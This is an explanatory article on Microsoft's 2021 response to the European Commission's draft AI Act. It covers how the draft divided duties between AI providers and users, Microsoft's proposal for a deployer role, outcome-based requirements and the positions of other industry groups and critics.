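# Microsoft's 2021 response to the European Commission's AI Act proposal

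## The draft law and the consultation

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published the proposal for it, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), on 21 April 2021 as COM(2021) 206, and it became law three years later as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Commission soon asked the public for comments on the draft, and Microsoft was one of the companies that replied. Microsoft wanted to change how the draft divided duties between companies that supply AI and companies that use it, a division the Commission had taken from the EU's product safety rules.

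### Levels of risk

The Commission made the strictness of the rules depend on what an AI system is for. Article 5 bans a few practices outright:

- manipulating people through techniques they cannot perceive, where this is likely to cause physical or psychological harm
- exploiting the age or disability of a vulnerable group, with the same condition about harm
- "social scoring" of citizens by public authorities
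- identifying people in public places in real time by their faces or other biometric data for law enforcement, apart from three narrow exceptions, such as the search for a missing child

High-risk AI systems are the next tier below the bans, and companies may sell them only if the systems meet a long set of requirements. Article 52 sets lighter rules on disclosure, so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot, when a system is reading their emotions and when a video is a deep fake. The Commission proposed only to encourage voluntary codes of conduct for everything else.

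The Commission counted three levels of risk. The legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) count four in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, because they treat the disclosure rules as a separate level. The levels can overlap. For example, a chatbot that interviews and scores job applicants would be high-risk, and its provider would also have to make sure applicants know they are talking to a machine.

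Article 6 of the draft classed AI systems as high-risk in two cases. The first was when a system was a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex II, such as machinery, toys, lifts or medical devices, or a safety component of one, and those laws required an outside body to assess the product before sale. The second was when a system was intended for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which fell into eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts. The Commission could later add uses to the list, but only within those eight areas.

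Both routes depend on a system's "intended purpose", which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. So the same software can fall into different classes. A program that scores short texts is high-risk if the provider sells it for ranking job applications, but not if the provider sells it for sorting customer complaints.

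### What the law required, and of whom

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for high-risk systems.

| Article | Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | A documented process, running through the system's whole life, to find and reduce risks in normal use and in foreseeable misuse |
| 10 | Data | Training and testing data that are "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete" and that suit the setting of use |
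| 11 | Technical documentation | A file, complete before sale, that lets authorities judge compliance |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Automatic logs of the system's operation |
| 13 | Information for users | Instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and known risks |
| 14 | Human oversight | Means for people to understand the system, override it and stop it |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Performance that suits the purpose, and resistance to faults and attacks |

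The data requirement was the most sensitive of these. The European Commission proposed fines for breaching Article 10 of up to €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, the same ceiling as for the banned practices. The ceiling for the other requirements was €20 million or 4%.

Nearly all of this fell to the provider, the company that developed an AI system, or had it developed, and sold it or put it into service under its own name. Article 16 made the provider responsible for meeting every requirement in the table. The provider had to run a quality management system, put the AI system through a conformity assessment (a check against the requirements) before sale, attach the CE mark and correct any faults discovered. Providers of Annex III systems also had to enter them in a public EU database.

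For most Annex III systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The exception is remote biometric identification, where an outside body must take part unless the provider has fully applied official technical standards and chooses to do the assessment alone. The Commission relied on self-assessment because professional certifiers had plenty of experience with product safety but little with the kind of risk these systems pose.

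The "user" in the draft is the organisation that operates the system under its own authority, such as an employer that screens applicants, rather than a consumer. The definition gives the applicants no role. Under Article 29, the user's main duty is to follow the provider's instructions. Where the user controls the input data, it must make sure that they are relevant to the system's intended purpose. It must also monitor the system's performance, keep the logs it controls, and, if it finds a serious incident or malfunction, stop using the system and tell the provider or distributor. Human oversight happens on the user's premises, but the provider either builds in the safeguards or tells the user which ones to apply.

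The estimated costs were split more evenly between suppliers and users than the duties were. The Commission estimated that the supplier of an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, would spend about €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance, plus €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. The user would spend an estimated €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time for oversight, where the use required it. On those figures, the user would have spent about as much as the supplier within two years.

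### A model made for products

The draft puts so much responsibility on the provider because it follows the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general model of product safety law. A manufacturer checks its product against legal requirements before sale, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, and the product can then move freely through the single market. National market surveillance authorities deal with problems afterwards. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that much of the draft's wording comes from a 2008 EU decision on the marketing of products.

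This makes good sense for a lift, because the manufacturer chooses the design, holds the drawings and can fix a fault before anyone uses the lift, while the building's owner can do none of that. Authorities also know which company to contact. The Commission likewise wanted one identifiable company to answer for each high-risk AI system, whether or not that company designed it.

A lift has a single, well-known purpose, but many AI products are cloud services that customers adapt to their own needs. Suppose a company rents out the text-scoring program described above without specifying a use. One customer sorts complaints with it and another ranks job applicants. Only the second use is on the Annex III list, and the company that built the program may not know about it.

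Under the product model, a supplier might escape the law by keeping its system's stated purpose vague. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius raised this problem with the ban on manipulative AI. Few vendors would admit to intending manipulation, and they could sell a general-purpose system for customers to reconfigure. Their example concerns Article 5, but the high-risk class also depends on the provider's stated purpose, so the same tactic should work there. They expected similar confusion over social scoring, with vendors blaming the authorities that bought the system and the authorities replying that the score alone had not decided the outcome.

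By contrast, a conscientious supplier that does name hiring as a purpose must foresee misuse, find data that suit the setting and design oversight for workplaces it has never seen. The employer has far fewer duties, even though it knows much more about these things.

### When the duties change hands

The Commission did provide for some cases in which another company takes over. Under Article 24, a manufacturer that sells a high-risk AI system together with its own regulated product, under its own name, takes on the provider's duties for the AI as well. Article 28 is broader. A distributor, importer, user or any other third party counts as a provider if it does one of three things:

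- (a) sells a high-risk system, or puts one into service, under its own name or trademark
- (b) changes the intended purpose of a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service
- (c) makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system

In cases (b) and (c), the original provider is no longer legally a provider. The new provider takes on all of the obligations, including the duty to document training data it may never have had access to.

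The wording of (b) leaves a gap. It covers a changed purpose only for "a high-risk AI system already placed on the market" or in service. The employer who ranks applicants with a general text-scoring service did not start with a high-risk system, so on a literal reading (b) does not apply. Nor does (c), which also requires a high-risk system. The definition of "substantial modification" includes a change of purpose, but it refers to the purpose "for which the AI system has been assessed", and nobody had to assess the text-scoring service.

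A regulator could also argue that an employer is the provider if it builds its own hiring system on top of the service and runs it under its own name. Such an employer probably fits the ordinary definition of a provider, which includes companies that develop AI for their own use. The argument is much weaker if the employer has only run CVs through an unchanged tool. The supplier can say that it never offered the tool for hiring. The Commission probably did not want a high-risk use to have no provider, and the final Act deals with this case expressly, but the 2021 text leaves the possibility open.

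The draft deals with companies further up the AI value chain, the firms involved from the making of a component to its use on people, mainly in recital 60. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. They help courts interpret the articles but create no duties themselves. Under recital 60, suppliers of software, tools, pre-trained models, data and network services should cooperate "as appropriate" with providers and users to enable them to comply. No article requires this, and the draft's definition of "operator", its umbrella term for the companies with duties under the law, leaves these suppliers out. A small firm that buys a pre-trained model and builds a recruitment product on it would therefore carry the full duties of a provider, and would have to try to get the information it needs from the model's maker by contract.

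Providers also depend on other companies' information after the sale. Article 61 requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring by collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its life and checking that it still meets the requirements. The European Commission thought this especially important for systems that continue to learn in use. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them. But users hold most of the evidence. Article 29 requires them to report risks, serious incidents and malfunctions to the provider, but does not require them to share ordinary performance data. A provider has to keep a system's logs only if a contract or another law gives it control over them. A provider could therefore be legally required to monitor a system even though its customers were not required to share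 the data it needed.

### The consultation

Anyone can comment on the Commission's proposals through its web portal, "Have Your Say". The law firm Cooley (2021) told its clients that comments on the AI Act would be public, and that the Commission would summarise them for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states. Those two institutions amend and adopt EU laws, so a company that commented was addressing them as much as the Commission, which had already finished its draft. None of the three institutions had to follow the comments or reply to them.

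The deadline moved several times. Cooley gave it as 22 June 2021, while CEPIS's *Have your say* (2021), a notice from a federation of European computing societies, gave 30 June. The period closed on 6 August with 304 responses, according to Kirk, Righini and colleagues at the law firm Latham & Watkins. A year earlier, the Commission had received 1,215 contributions, about four times as many, on its White Paper on AI, the policy document that preceded the draft. More than half of the White Paper respondents who gave a view on enforcement wanted high-risk AI to face self-assessment before sale and official checks afterwards, roughly what the Commission then proposed for Annex III.

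Microsoft had also responded to the White Paper consultation, in June 2020. Klynge summarised the response for the company in *Trust and Excellence Made in Europe*. Microsoft welcomed a regulatory framework for high-risk AI. It said developers should be open about the limits and risks of their systems, and that if they would not do so voluntarily, the law should require it, at least for high-risk uses. It also wanted different rules and compliance regimes for risks to safety and risks to fundamental rights. It asked the Commission to make clear which requirements applied to "developers, deployers or other end-users", and to assign each responsibility to whoever was best placed to meet it.

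The 2021 draft partly achieved this. It named the responsible parties and had separate assessment procedures for regulated products and for most Annex III uses, although Articles 9 to 15 applied to both. The Commission nearly always treated the provider as best placed to comply. Microsoft took up that point again in its response to the draft. Microsoft's *A Balancing Act* (2021) summarised that response on 16 September.

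## What Microsoft asked for and why

Microsoft supported the "vision and direction" of the AI Act and asked for three changes. It wanted the law to give each duty to the company best able to carry it out, to set outcomes and processes rather than detailed instructions, and to make whoever is closest to a system's use responsible for post-market monitoring.

The September summary outlines these requests. The full response is on the Commission's feedback portal under the reference F2665556. *Talking Past Each Other?* (Evers, 2024), which compares how the Commission, Google and Microsoft discuss AI ethics, quotes the response on training data and fairness. Two separate documents help explain the reasoning. The first is Microsoft's comments of 15 September to NIST, the US standards body, which was preparing voluntary guidance on AI risk (Microsoft, 2021). The second, *Will the EU’s planned AI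 regulation safeguard fundamental rights and encourage innovation?* (2021), is Microsoft's account of a panel on 31 May, where Cornelia Kutterer of its European government affairs team discussed the draft.

Microsoft agreed with much of the Commission's proposal. In its comments to NIST, the company endorsed the focus on high-risk uses, self-assessment by providers, reliance on technical standards and voluntary codes of conduct. Kutterer told the panel that the Commission "did a great job" of working out what to ban and what to treat as high-risk.

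Microsoft also made its case to the Commission in private. Schyns (2023) obtained records of these contacts through freedom of information requests for *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. Within days of the proposal, Microsoft asked the Commission for a meeting. In July 2021 its lobbyists met Roberto Viola of DG CNECT, the department in charge of the draft, and they discussed the draft's possible effects on start-ups and small businesses.

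### Suppliers and deployers

Microsoft suggested adding a "deployer" role, responsible for "the implementation of AI systems", and moving "technology suppliers" from recital 60 into the articles. It wanted accountability to fall on "those closest to the potentially impacted citizens", particularly for the services listed in Annex III.

The draft already had a "user", but Microsoft's deployer seems to be a broader role. The draft's user receives a finished system and follows the instructions. In the comments to NIST, Microsoft described deployers as organisations that decide how, where and when to use an AI model in a final system, often combining services from several suppliers. Microsoft considered them best placed to find and reduce the risks of a specific use because they understand that use. A company that assembles a hiring tool from rented components would fit this description much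 better than it fits the draft's definition of a user. The summary does not define the new role, so its exact limits are unclear.

The binding rules on cooperation in Microsoft's request about technology suppliers would have helped small firms that build on another company's model. But the separate legal role for suppliers might also have come with far fewer duties than the provider's, and Microsoft would often have been in that role. The summary does not list the duties Microsoft had in mind.

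### The restaurant example

Microsoft illustrated the problem with the example of a restaurant that uses a text analytics service, software that extracts information such as key phrases or opinions from text. The restaurant uses the service to find positive feedback in large numbers of customer reviews. It then uses the same service to search CVs for key words, to help it identify applicants with the skills it wants.

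The software is identical in both cases, but the consequences of a mistake are very different. If the service misreads a review, the restaurant gets a slightly wrong picture of what its customers think, whereas an applicant whose skill it misses because of unusual wording may lose the chance of a job and never find out why. Annex III lists recruitment but not reading reviews.

Under the 2021 draft, neither company would have had any high-risk duties for the reviews. For the CVs, their duties would have depended on how the supplier sold the service and what the restaurant did with it.

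| Situation | Who is the provider? | What the supplier owes | What the restaurant owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier sells the service for screening CVs | The supplier | All the provider's duties | The user's duties, such as following instructions and monitoring |
| The supplier names no hiring use, and the restaurant runs CVs through the unchanged service | Possibly nobody | No high-risk duties | No clear high-risk duties |
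| The restaurant builds its own shortlisting system on the service and runs it under its own name | Probably the restaurant | Cooperation under recital 60, which is not binding | All the provider's duties |

Microsoft's example most resembles the middle row, where the gap in Article 28 appears. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (2022) says the draft distributes responsibility for compliance across the supply chain. That is true in many cases but not this one, because a tool for reading reviews was not originally high-risk. Microsoft did not make this point in its summary, though it may be the best argument for a deployer role. If the role depended on actual use, the restaurant would have duties from the first CV it scanned.

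The last row has the opposite problem, because the restaurant would have too many duties. *Out of Context* (2023), a study of AI that companies rent as an online service, concludes that customers who become providers this way would "lack anything like the information needed" to comply.

The example implies that risk depends on how a tool is used rather than on the tool itself. The Commission agreed, at least in principle. Lucilla Sioli, the Commission director responsible for AI, told the May panel that "we are regulating the use of AI systems", and that the Commission wanted certain uses checked before they reached the market. But a general text service has no single use to check at that point. Kutterer objected that the provider had to define the intended use even though there were "gazillions of potential uses", especially for what Kutterer called foundational AI systems.

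Microsoft proposed classifying a system as high-risk based on its actual use, which makes the deployer responsible for recognising a high-risk use. If the supplier had to prepare for every possible use, it would have to treat every customer as a possible employer, and restaurants that only wanted to read their reviews would probably pay for the extra work. If the supplier could ignore any use it had not named, job applicants might have no protection.

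This would be a lot to ask of a restaurant, which may never have heard of Annex III. It also fits poorly with Microsoft's concern for small businesses, which Kutterer raised at the panel as well. Microsoft did acknowledge to NIST that smaller organisations would need help setting up processes to manage AI risk.

### What the supplier cannot see

Microsoft's main reason for giving more duties to customers was that suppliers "frequently have no visibility" into how customers build AI services into their own systems. This is plausible in the restaurant example, where the supplier would not normally know that the restaurant had switched from reviews to CVs, which key words the manager had chosen, or whether anyone read the CVs the software passed over. The restaurant knows these things and can change them.

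Microsoft told NIST that the customer's choices matter even more when the customer "fine-tunes" a model by training it further on its own data. If the restaurant fine-tuned a model on past hires' CVs, which the supplier may never have seen, the model might learn to favour applicants who resembled those hires.

However, suppliers that do not know how customers will use their services can ask about their plans, forbid certain uses by contract or sell a separate version for hiring. *Out of Context* suggests that regulations could limit the acceptable uses of AI services and address monitoring for misuse. Inspecting customers' text would raise privacy problems, especially with CVs, but asking about intended uses at sign-up would not.

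A bigger problem with the argument is that the supplier's lack of visibility is a good reason to give the restaurant duties, but does not show that the supplier should have few. The restaurant cannot see the training data or test results. If the service were worse at recognising skills in CVs by people writing in a second language, a restaurant with 30 applicants would probably never notice. The supplier could find out by testing the service on a few thousand CVs, and only the supplier could fix the underlying model.

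Microsoft's texts contain a partial answer. In the summary, Microsoft accepts that suppliers are accountable for developing their systems responsibly, "including testing, providing transparency, and adopting governance procedures". It also told NIST that developers should cooperate with deployers and tell them what a system can and cannot do. Microsoft already published "Transparency Notes" for several of its AI services, describing their capabilities and limits and how the setting in which they were used might affect performance. If such a note warned of the problem with second-language CVs, the restaurant could read those CVs by hand.

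That division of work is sensible, but the summary leaves open which of the supplier's tasks should be legal duties, who would check them and what the penalty would be for doing them badly. Microsoft published its Transparency Notes voluntarily, whereas Article 13 of the draft would have required providers of high-risk systems to supply similar information or risk a fine.

Microsoft also objected to Article 64 of the draft, which would have given authorities full access to a provider's training and testing data and, in some cases, its source code. According to Evers, both Microsoft and Google objected on grounds of security, data protection, trade secrets and technology. These are legitimate concerns, and a company could have them while accepting other kinds of inspection. But if the law had followed Microsoft on both points, an authority investigating the restaurant's hiring might have been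 unable to get answers from the restaurant or the relevant data from the supplier.

Microsoft used two tests for assigning duties. It asked who was "best suited to meet certain obligations", and it also wanted those closest to the people affected to be accountable. Both tests would make the restaurant responsible for overseeing its own shortlisting. The tests conflict over training data, because the supplier is best suited to act but furthest from the applicants. Microsoft's case is much stronger on the "best suited" test, which would leave the supplier with substantial duties.

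Later research supports dividing the duties in this way. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that no single company in the chain fully understands how the system works, so a law that puts the full burden on one company makes it liable for things outside its knowledge and control. This is an objection to the draft's heavy reliance on the provider, but it would apply equally to a law that relied mainly on the deployer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto end users, which can make it less effective when the responsible party lacks practical control. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) finds that, in recruitment, companies building on other firms' models still face significant information gaps under the final Act.

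Microsoft went further in an open letter to the Council's Czech presidency in autumn 2022, which Schyns quotes. The company wrote that a supplier that does not know the purpose of a general-purpose tool cannot meet "any of the requirements" for high-risk systems. That claim is too strong, because a supplier can document its training data, build in logging and protect its model from attacks without knowing what each customer does. But it does need to know the purpose to judge whether its data represent a restaurant's applicants, or to design oversight for the manager who reads the shortlist.

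### Outcomes instead of instructions

Microsoft's second request concerned the content of the requirements for high-risk AI. The company welcomed the aim of a single set for all high-risk systems, but considered many of the draft's requirements too prescriptive or too focused on specific scenarios. It thought they might work in some cases and be ineffective in others.

Microsoft's main example in the passages Evers quotes is Article 10, which required training data to be "free of errors and complete". Microsoft called this "unworkable in some scenarios" because some data points will always be missing, and because nobody can reliably detect the mistakes people make when they report information about themselves. It called the requirement "inadequate in others" because good data do not guarantee a fair system. Microsoft considered model design and continuous testing in real use equally important,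 and added that nobody can ever fully "de-bias" an AI system.

Microsoft proposed measuring results instead. Among other requirements, it suggested that high-risk systems provide "a similar quality of service for relevant demographic groups". In the comments to NIST, Microsoft explained quality of service as whether a system works as well for one person as for another. It also mentioned the goal that high-risk systems allocate resources or opportunities similarly across the affected groups.

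A service can meet one of these goals without meeting the other. The restaurant's service might meet the quality-of-service requirement by identifying skills equally well in men's and women's CVs. The shortlist could still contain few women if the manager's key words described jobs that mostly men had held. The supplier has most control over how accurately the service identifies skills, while the restaurant chooses the key words. So a law based on outcomes would still have to specify which company is responsible for which outcome.

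An outcome rule has a clear advantage over Article 10 as drafted. It would allow a system that treated people well even if its training data had a few errors, and it would catch one that had excellent data but treated people badly. Evers is sceptical, and argues that such rules may keep regulators from seeing questionable processes and let companies define success. The word "similar" is vague, but Evers also points out that the draft never defined terms such as "representative", which gave companies room for interpretation too.

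Measurement may be the harder problem. Microsoft told NIST that researchers had made significant advances in measuring quality of service for computer vision, but that many questions about harms such as the reinforcement of stereotypes were still at the research stage. An authority can hardly enforce an outcome that nobody knows how to measure, which is a good reason to keep some requirements about process, as Microsoft also wanted. The company's internal Responsible AI Standard combined concrete goals with set procedures, including an impact assessment for each system. Microsoft was therefore recommending an approach it had already adopted, which gave it practical experience to draw on but also meant that such a law would probably suit it better than many of its competitors.

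### Monitoring after the sale

Microsoft's third request was to allocate post-market monitoring "closest to its uses". Article 61 gave this task to the provider. Microsoft saw this as another problem with basing the Act on product safety law, because AI's risks are "sociotechnical", meaning they depend on the society and organisation around a system as well as on the technology.

The restaurant is better placed to notice some problems, such as the software repeatedly passing over good cooks or handling applications for a new kind of job poorly. The supplier would not know about either problem unless the restaurant reported it.

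Microsoft gave NIST two reasons why an AI system's performance can change over time. The tasks people give it may change, which the customer is best placed to notice. Maintenance and updates, which the supplier usually handles when AI is an online service, may also change the data, the model or its functions. For example, an update might make the service slightly worse at reading CVs for hundreds of businesses at once. Each business would see a handful of odd results at most, and only a company that collected reports from all of them could find the pattern. Microsoft's explanation therefore supports shared monitoring, in which customers watch how the system works for them and the supplier combines their reports. The summary does not specify how much of the monitoring should stay with the supplier.

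### Police use of facial recognition

At the end of its summary, Microsoft saw opportunities to strengthen the protection of fundamental rights where law enforcement uses remote biometric identification, but it made no specific proposal there. Kutterer had said at the May panel that Microsoft had called for the regulation of facial recognition since 2018 and generally supported the Commission's approach, while leaving the exact exceptions and safeguards to legislators. Kutterer also thought that additional transparency duties for the police would improve the draft. The draft would treat the police as "users", so here too Microsoft wanted more duties for the organisation using the technology.

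## Where other companies and critics stood

Much of the technology industry agreed with Microsoft that the draft gave suppliers too many duties and their customers too few. Several trade associations also wanted a narrower definition of AI and a tighter list of high-risk uses, neither of which was among Microsoft's three requests. Critics agreed that the product safety model was a poor fit for AI, but thought the industry's solution would leave the largest suppliers with hardly any duties.

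### The trade associations

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2021), a think tank within the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth that is funded by the firm and 80 member companies, responded on 29 July. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), which represents the digital industry in Europe, released its initial findings on 10 August. BSA, a software trade association whose members included Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Salesforce, published its recommendations the same month. On 4 October, CIPL, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and eight other organisations signed the *Joint Letter on the European Commission’s Proposal for an AI Act* (2021).

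| | Definition of AI | Annex III | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Not among its three requests | Supported the focus on high-risk uses | Write suppliers and deployers into the articles |
| BSA | Cover only what people commonly consider AI | Describe specific scenarios, not whole sectors | The developer is not a provider, but a customer with a high-risk use is |
| DIGITALEUROPE | Leave out basic statistical and search methods | Keep a detailed list, but make it more concrete | Let companies divide duties by contract |
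| CIPL | Cover only systems that learn by themselves | Keep the list narrow | The deployer has primary responsibility |
| Joint Letter | Separate AI from traditional software | Reconsider "task allocation" at work | Clarify roles, because suppliers often lack the knowledge to comply |

The draft's definition of AI covered machine learning as well as logic-based and statistical methods that companies have used for decades. DIGITALEUROPE objected that companies would have to check software that people don't normally think of as AI. National AI associations from seven countries, including Germany, France and Poland, also called the definition too broad in the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission’s regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021).

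CIPL's alternative definition of AI was much narrower. It would exclude, for example, a manager's fixed points system for CVs that deducts marks for every gap in employment, although such a system could reject carers and people who had been ill as reliably as a trained model would. CIPL thought that the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and other existing rules were enough for such systems.

The industry's favourite example from Annex III was "task allocation", which the draft listed under employment. BSA pointed out, fairly, that this wording could cover software that routes phone calls to staff. But the signatories of the Joint Letter included associations for delivery and ride-hailing platforms, which use algorithms to assign work. That use is much harder to call harmless, because it can determine a courier's pay for the day. The signatories asked the Commission to weigh the rule's benefits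 against the drawbacks of restricting access to flexible work.

CIPL also wanted stricter evidence before the Commission could add a use to the list. The draft let the Commission consider reports and documented allegations of harm, but CIPL wanted it to rely on final decisions by courts or administrative bodies, made after the company had a chance to defend itself. This would protect companies from unfounded claims, but somebody would have to suffer harm and win a case before the Commission could add the use.

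In *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) asked instead for a power to add uses outside the draft's eight areas, such as digital assistants that offer financial, legal or medical advice. Most of these academics were at Cambridge centres, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They also wanted the list to cover harm to society as a whole. For example, an assistant might steer millions of people towards certain products or ideas without noticeably harming any one of them.

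The industry was most united in opposing the requirement that data be "free of errors and complete", which all four texts criticised. CIPL explained that much machine learning depends on hand-labelled examples, and that even expert labellers make mistakes and disagree. DIGITALEUROPE added that developers sometimes need to train a system on flawed data so that it can cope with flawed data in use.

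CIPL and the Joint Letter suggested replacing the requirement with "best efforts" or "industry standards". Microsoft proposed a similar quality of service for different demographic groups, which would have been harder to satisfy because a company can make its best efforts and still sell a system that works badly for some people.

### Who answers for general-purpose AI

Microsoft's summary did not define "deployer", but BSA defined deployers as companies that use AI models directly or combine them into larger systems, such as a customer that builds text analytics into its customer management software. BSA preferred the word to "user" because the deployer decides what the system is for.

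BSA was also more explicit than Microsoft about general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can serve many uses and is often built into other firms' products. Under its proposed addition to Article 28, a customer that used, trained or modified a general-purpose system in a way that made it high-risk would become the provider, and the original developer would not count as one. BSA would not treat companies that supply software tools, pre-trained models or data as providers either.

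This would close the gap in Microsoft's restaurant example by making the restaurant clearly the provider. But the restaurant would then have all the provider's duties, and its supplier would have no legal duty to help it meet them. Microsoft at least accepted that suppliers were accountable for testing and transparency.

BSA found it unclear whether a developer could become subject to the high-risk rules retroactively because a customer had put the developer's system to a high-risk use. A company cannot carry out a pre-sale check after it has sold the product. As BSA read the draft, a cautious developer would have to meet every requirement just in case, or forbid its customers by contract from using the system in any area listed as high-risk.

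CIPL and Google offered deployers more help. CIPL said suppliers could provide all the information deployers needed, but should not be responsible for uses they could not control. Google had also called for a separate category of "deployers", according to a June 2022 report in the New Statesman. It was willing to supply information to show that deployers were complying, but would have had no further obligations. DIGITALEUROPE preferred to let the companies settle such matters in their contracts.

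Some of these submissions closely resemble each other. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) asked that users be held responsible for high-risk uses of general-purpose tools, in nearly the same words as BSA. Microsoft did not sign the Joint Letter, but the letter's sentence about suppliers having "no visibility" into their customers' systems closely matches the summary Microsoft had published less than three weeks earlier. Trade associations often coordinate, which is not improper, but the number of submissions probably overstates the number of independent opinions.

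The industry's campaign intensified in 2022, when the Council considered placing duties on the makers of general-purpose AI. In September, BSA led a statement by ten associations urging the EU to reject the idea, which BSA (2022) said would place "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI" and harm open-source development. The US government made a similar case to the Council's Czech presidency that month, according to Schyns. In November, an industry *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022) still asked for separate definitions of developers and deployers.

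In its own letter to the Czech presidency that autumn, which Schyns quotes, Microsoft saw "no need" for a specific section on general-purpose AI. Its position was firmer than in its 2021 summary, where it had asked for the articles to include suppliers.

In a paper it gave the Commission in July 2022, Google said the rules on data governance, human oversight and transparency would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice" for general-purpose systems. Its point about oversight is convincing, but its point about transparency is weaker because Microsoft was already publishing its Transparency Notes.

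### The critics' case

In *Expert opinion*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards (2022) agreed with much of Microsoft's analysis of the problem. "AI is not a dishwasher", Edwards wrote, and what customers do with it may matter as much as how the maker built it. Edwards also wanted to replace the word "user" with "deployer", and thought that only deployers could put human oversight into practice. Edwards and Microsoft disagreed over what the supplier should still be responsible for.

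Edwards gave an example of how a system can pass through many hands:

1. An academic publishes a new method for training models.
2. A start-up uses it to offer a free machine learning service.
3. A cloud company builds the trained model into software that it sells.
4. A government department buys the software and uses it to deliver a public service.

The system might become high-risk only at the last step. By then, the department may have no access to the model or its training data, no staff able to assess them and no right under its licence to change anything. The companies further up the supply chain can say they never intended a high-risk use. Some of them have no contract with each other, so the department cannot rely on its own supplier to pass on a demand for information. Edwards thought that even where a contract existed, it was highly unlikely to include a right to see the training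 data or compel changes.

This is a serious problem for BSA's proposal and DIGITALEUROPE's reliance on contracts. They would make clear which company was responsible without ensuring that it could do the work. When a November 2021 Council draft took a similar approach, Edwards objected that it "exculpates the large tech suppliers", who control the models and have the resources to test and modify them.

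Google's offer to share information would help, but how much would depend on the exceptions. When the Council later considered a duty to share information with downstream companies, Edwards told the New Statesman that the exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information could make the duty almost worthless. Edwards also thought that the makers of general-purpose AI would find human oversight extremely hard to guarantee, and that deployers could do little about it alone.

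Clarke and colleagues had warned about the same gap in August 2021. They gave the example of a company that adapts a general language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, for legal or medical decisions. The draft did not make clear whether the model's maker or the company adapting it had to comply, and they expected this to create loopholes. They urged the Commission to settle the question before such systems dominated the market. OpenAI released ChatGPT 15 months later, while the EU institutions were still arguing about the question.

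The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory objected mainly to how much of the market an exemption would cover. Few small companies will build models from scratch, so exempting the makers of the original models "tears a massive hole in the regulation", Schyns wrote in the group's February 2023 report. It would also give people who suffer discrimination little chance of holding those makers to account. If one model has learned to undervalue women's CVs, every recruitment product built on it may have the same fault, and each of the model's customers would have to discover it separately.

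Sebastiano Toffaletti, secretary general of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of the alliance's members to sign BSA's September 2022 statement. The alliance advised them not to, because it saw no benefit for small firms. Schyns explained that the exemption would leave those firms, rather than the big suppliers, with the compliance work.

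Another network, Allied for Startups, did sign. Its sponsors included Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, though it said they had no voting rights and that it formed its positions with its member associations. It also argued that the proposed duties would apply to many European start-ups. They would apply to any start-up that makes general-purpose models, but far more small firms are likely to build on other companies' models than to train their own.

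In the New Statesman, DIGITALEUROPE's director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, replied to the critics that most customers would never use a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, so it made little sense to apply all the requirements to every general-purpose system. She also argued that the Commission had underestimated the costs because it had assumed average IT salaries rather than the higher pay of compliance officers. She said some estimates ran from €100,000 to €300,000 for a single AI product. The Commission's figure was roughly €9,000 to €14,500 for an average high-risk system.

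If the higher estimates are right, they are a good reason to limit the duties of general-purpose suppliers, and an even better reason not to give the same duties to a recruitment firm with 20 employees. Some of the work, such as documenting a model's training data, costs about the same whether ten customers rely on the model or ten thousand, so it is cheapest for the supplier to do it once. But someone in every workplace has to check whether managers use a shortlist sensibly.

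Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, took a position between the two sides and wanted companies along the supply chain to share responsibility (Mozilla, 2022). It warned that putting the full burden on those who publish open-source general-purpose AI would give them a reason to hide their models from public scrutiny and could hold back safety research.

### Access to lawmakers

Most of what is known about Microsoft's private contacts comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU. Its documents are useful evidence, but it chose which passages to publish and has a definite opinion about what they mean.

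In an email of 26 April 2021, five days after the proposal, Microsoft asked the Commission where the Act placed Europe between the United States and China, "where AI is less regulated". It also asked about the benefits of AI that the Act would encourage. The minutes of its July meeting record a discussion of the EU and US positions on the draft. The passages Schyns published from the email and minutes concern competitiveness and do not mention the division of duties between suppliers and deployers.

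Schyns counted European Parliament members' lobby meetings about AI, using 35,287 lobby meetings that members had recorded and the transparency project Parltrack collected on 16 January 2023. Schyns found 1,012 meetings, with 551 lobbyists, whose descriptions mentioned AI or the Parliament's special committee on it. Google had the most meetings, with 28, followed by the consumer organisation BEUC with 18 and Microsoft with 14. Companies and trade associations together accounted for 56% of the meetings, and civil society groups for 13%.

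These figures are almost certainly too low. Only the members leading work on a law for the Parliament or their political group had to report meetings, and some of them did so only after Schyns contacted them. Neither members' assistants, who do much of the drafting, nor national diplomats in the Council had to report theirs. But the count includes meetings about AI in general, so some may not have concerned the Act.

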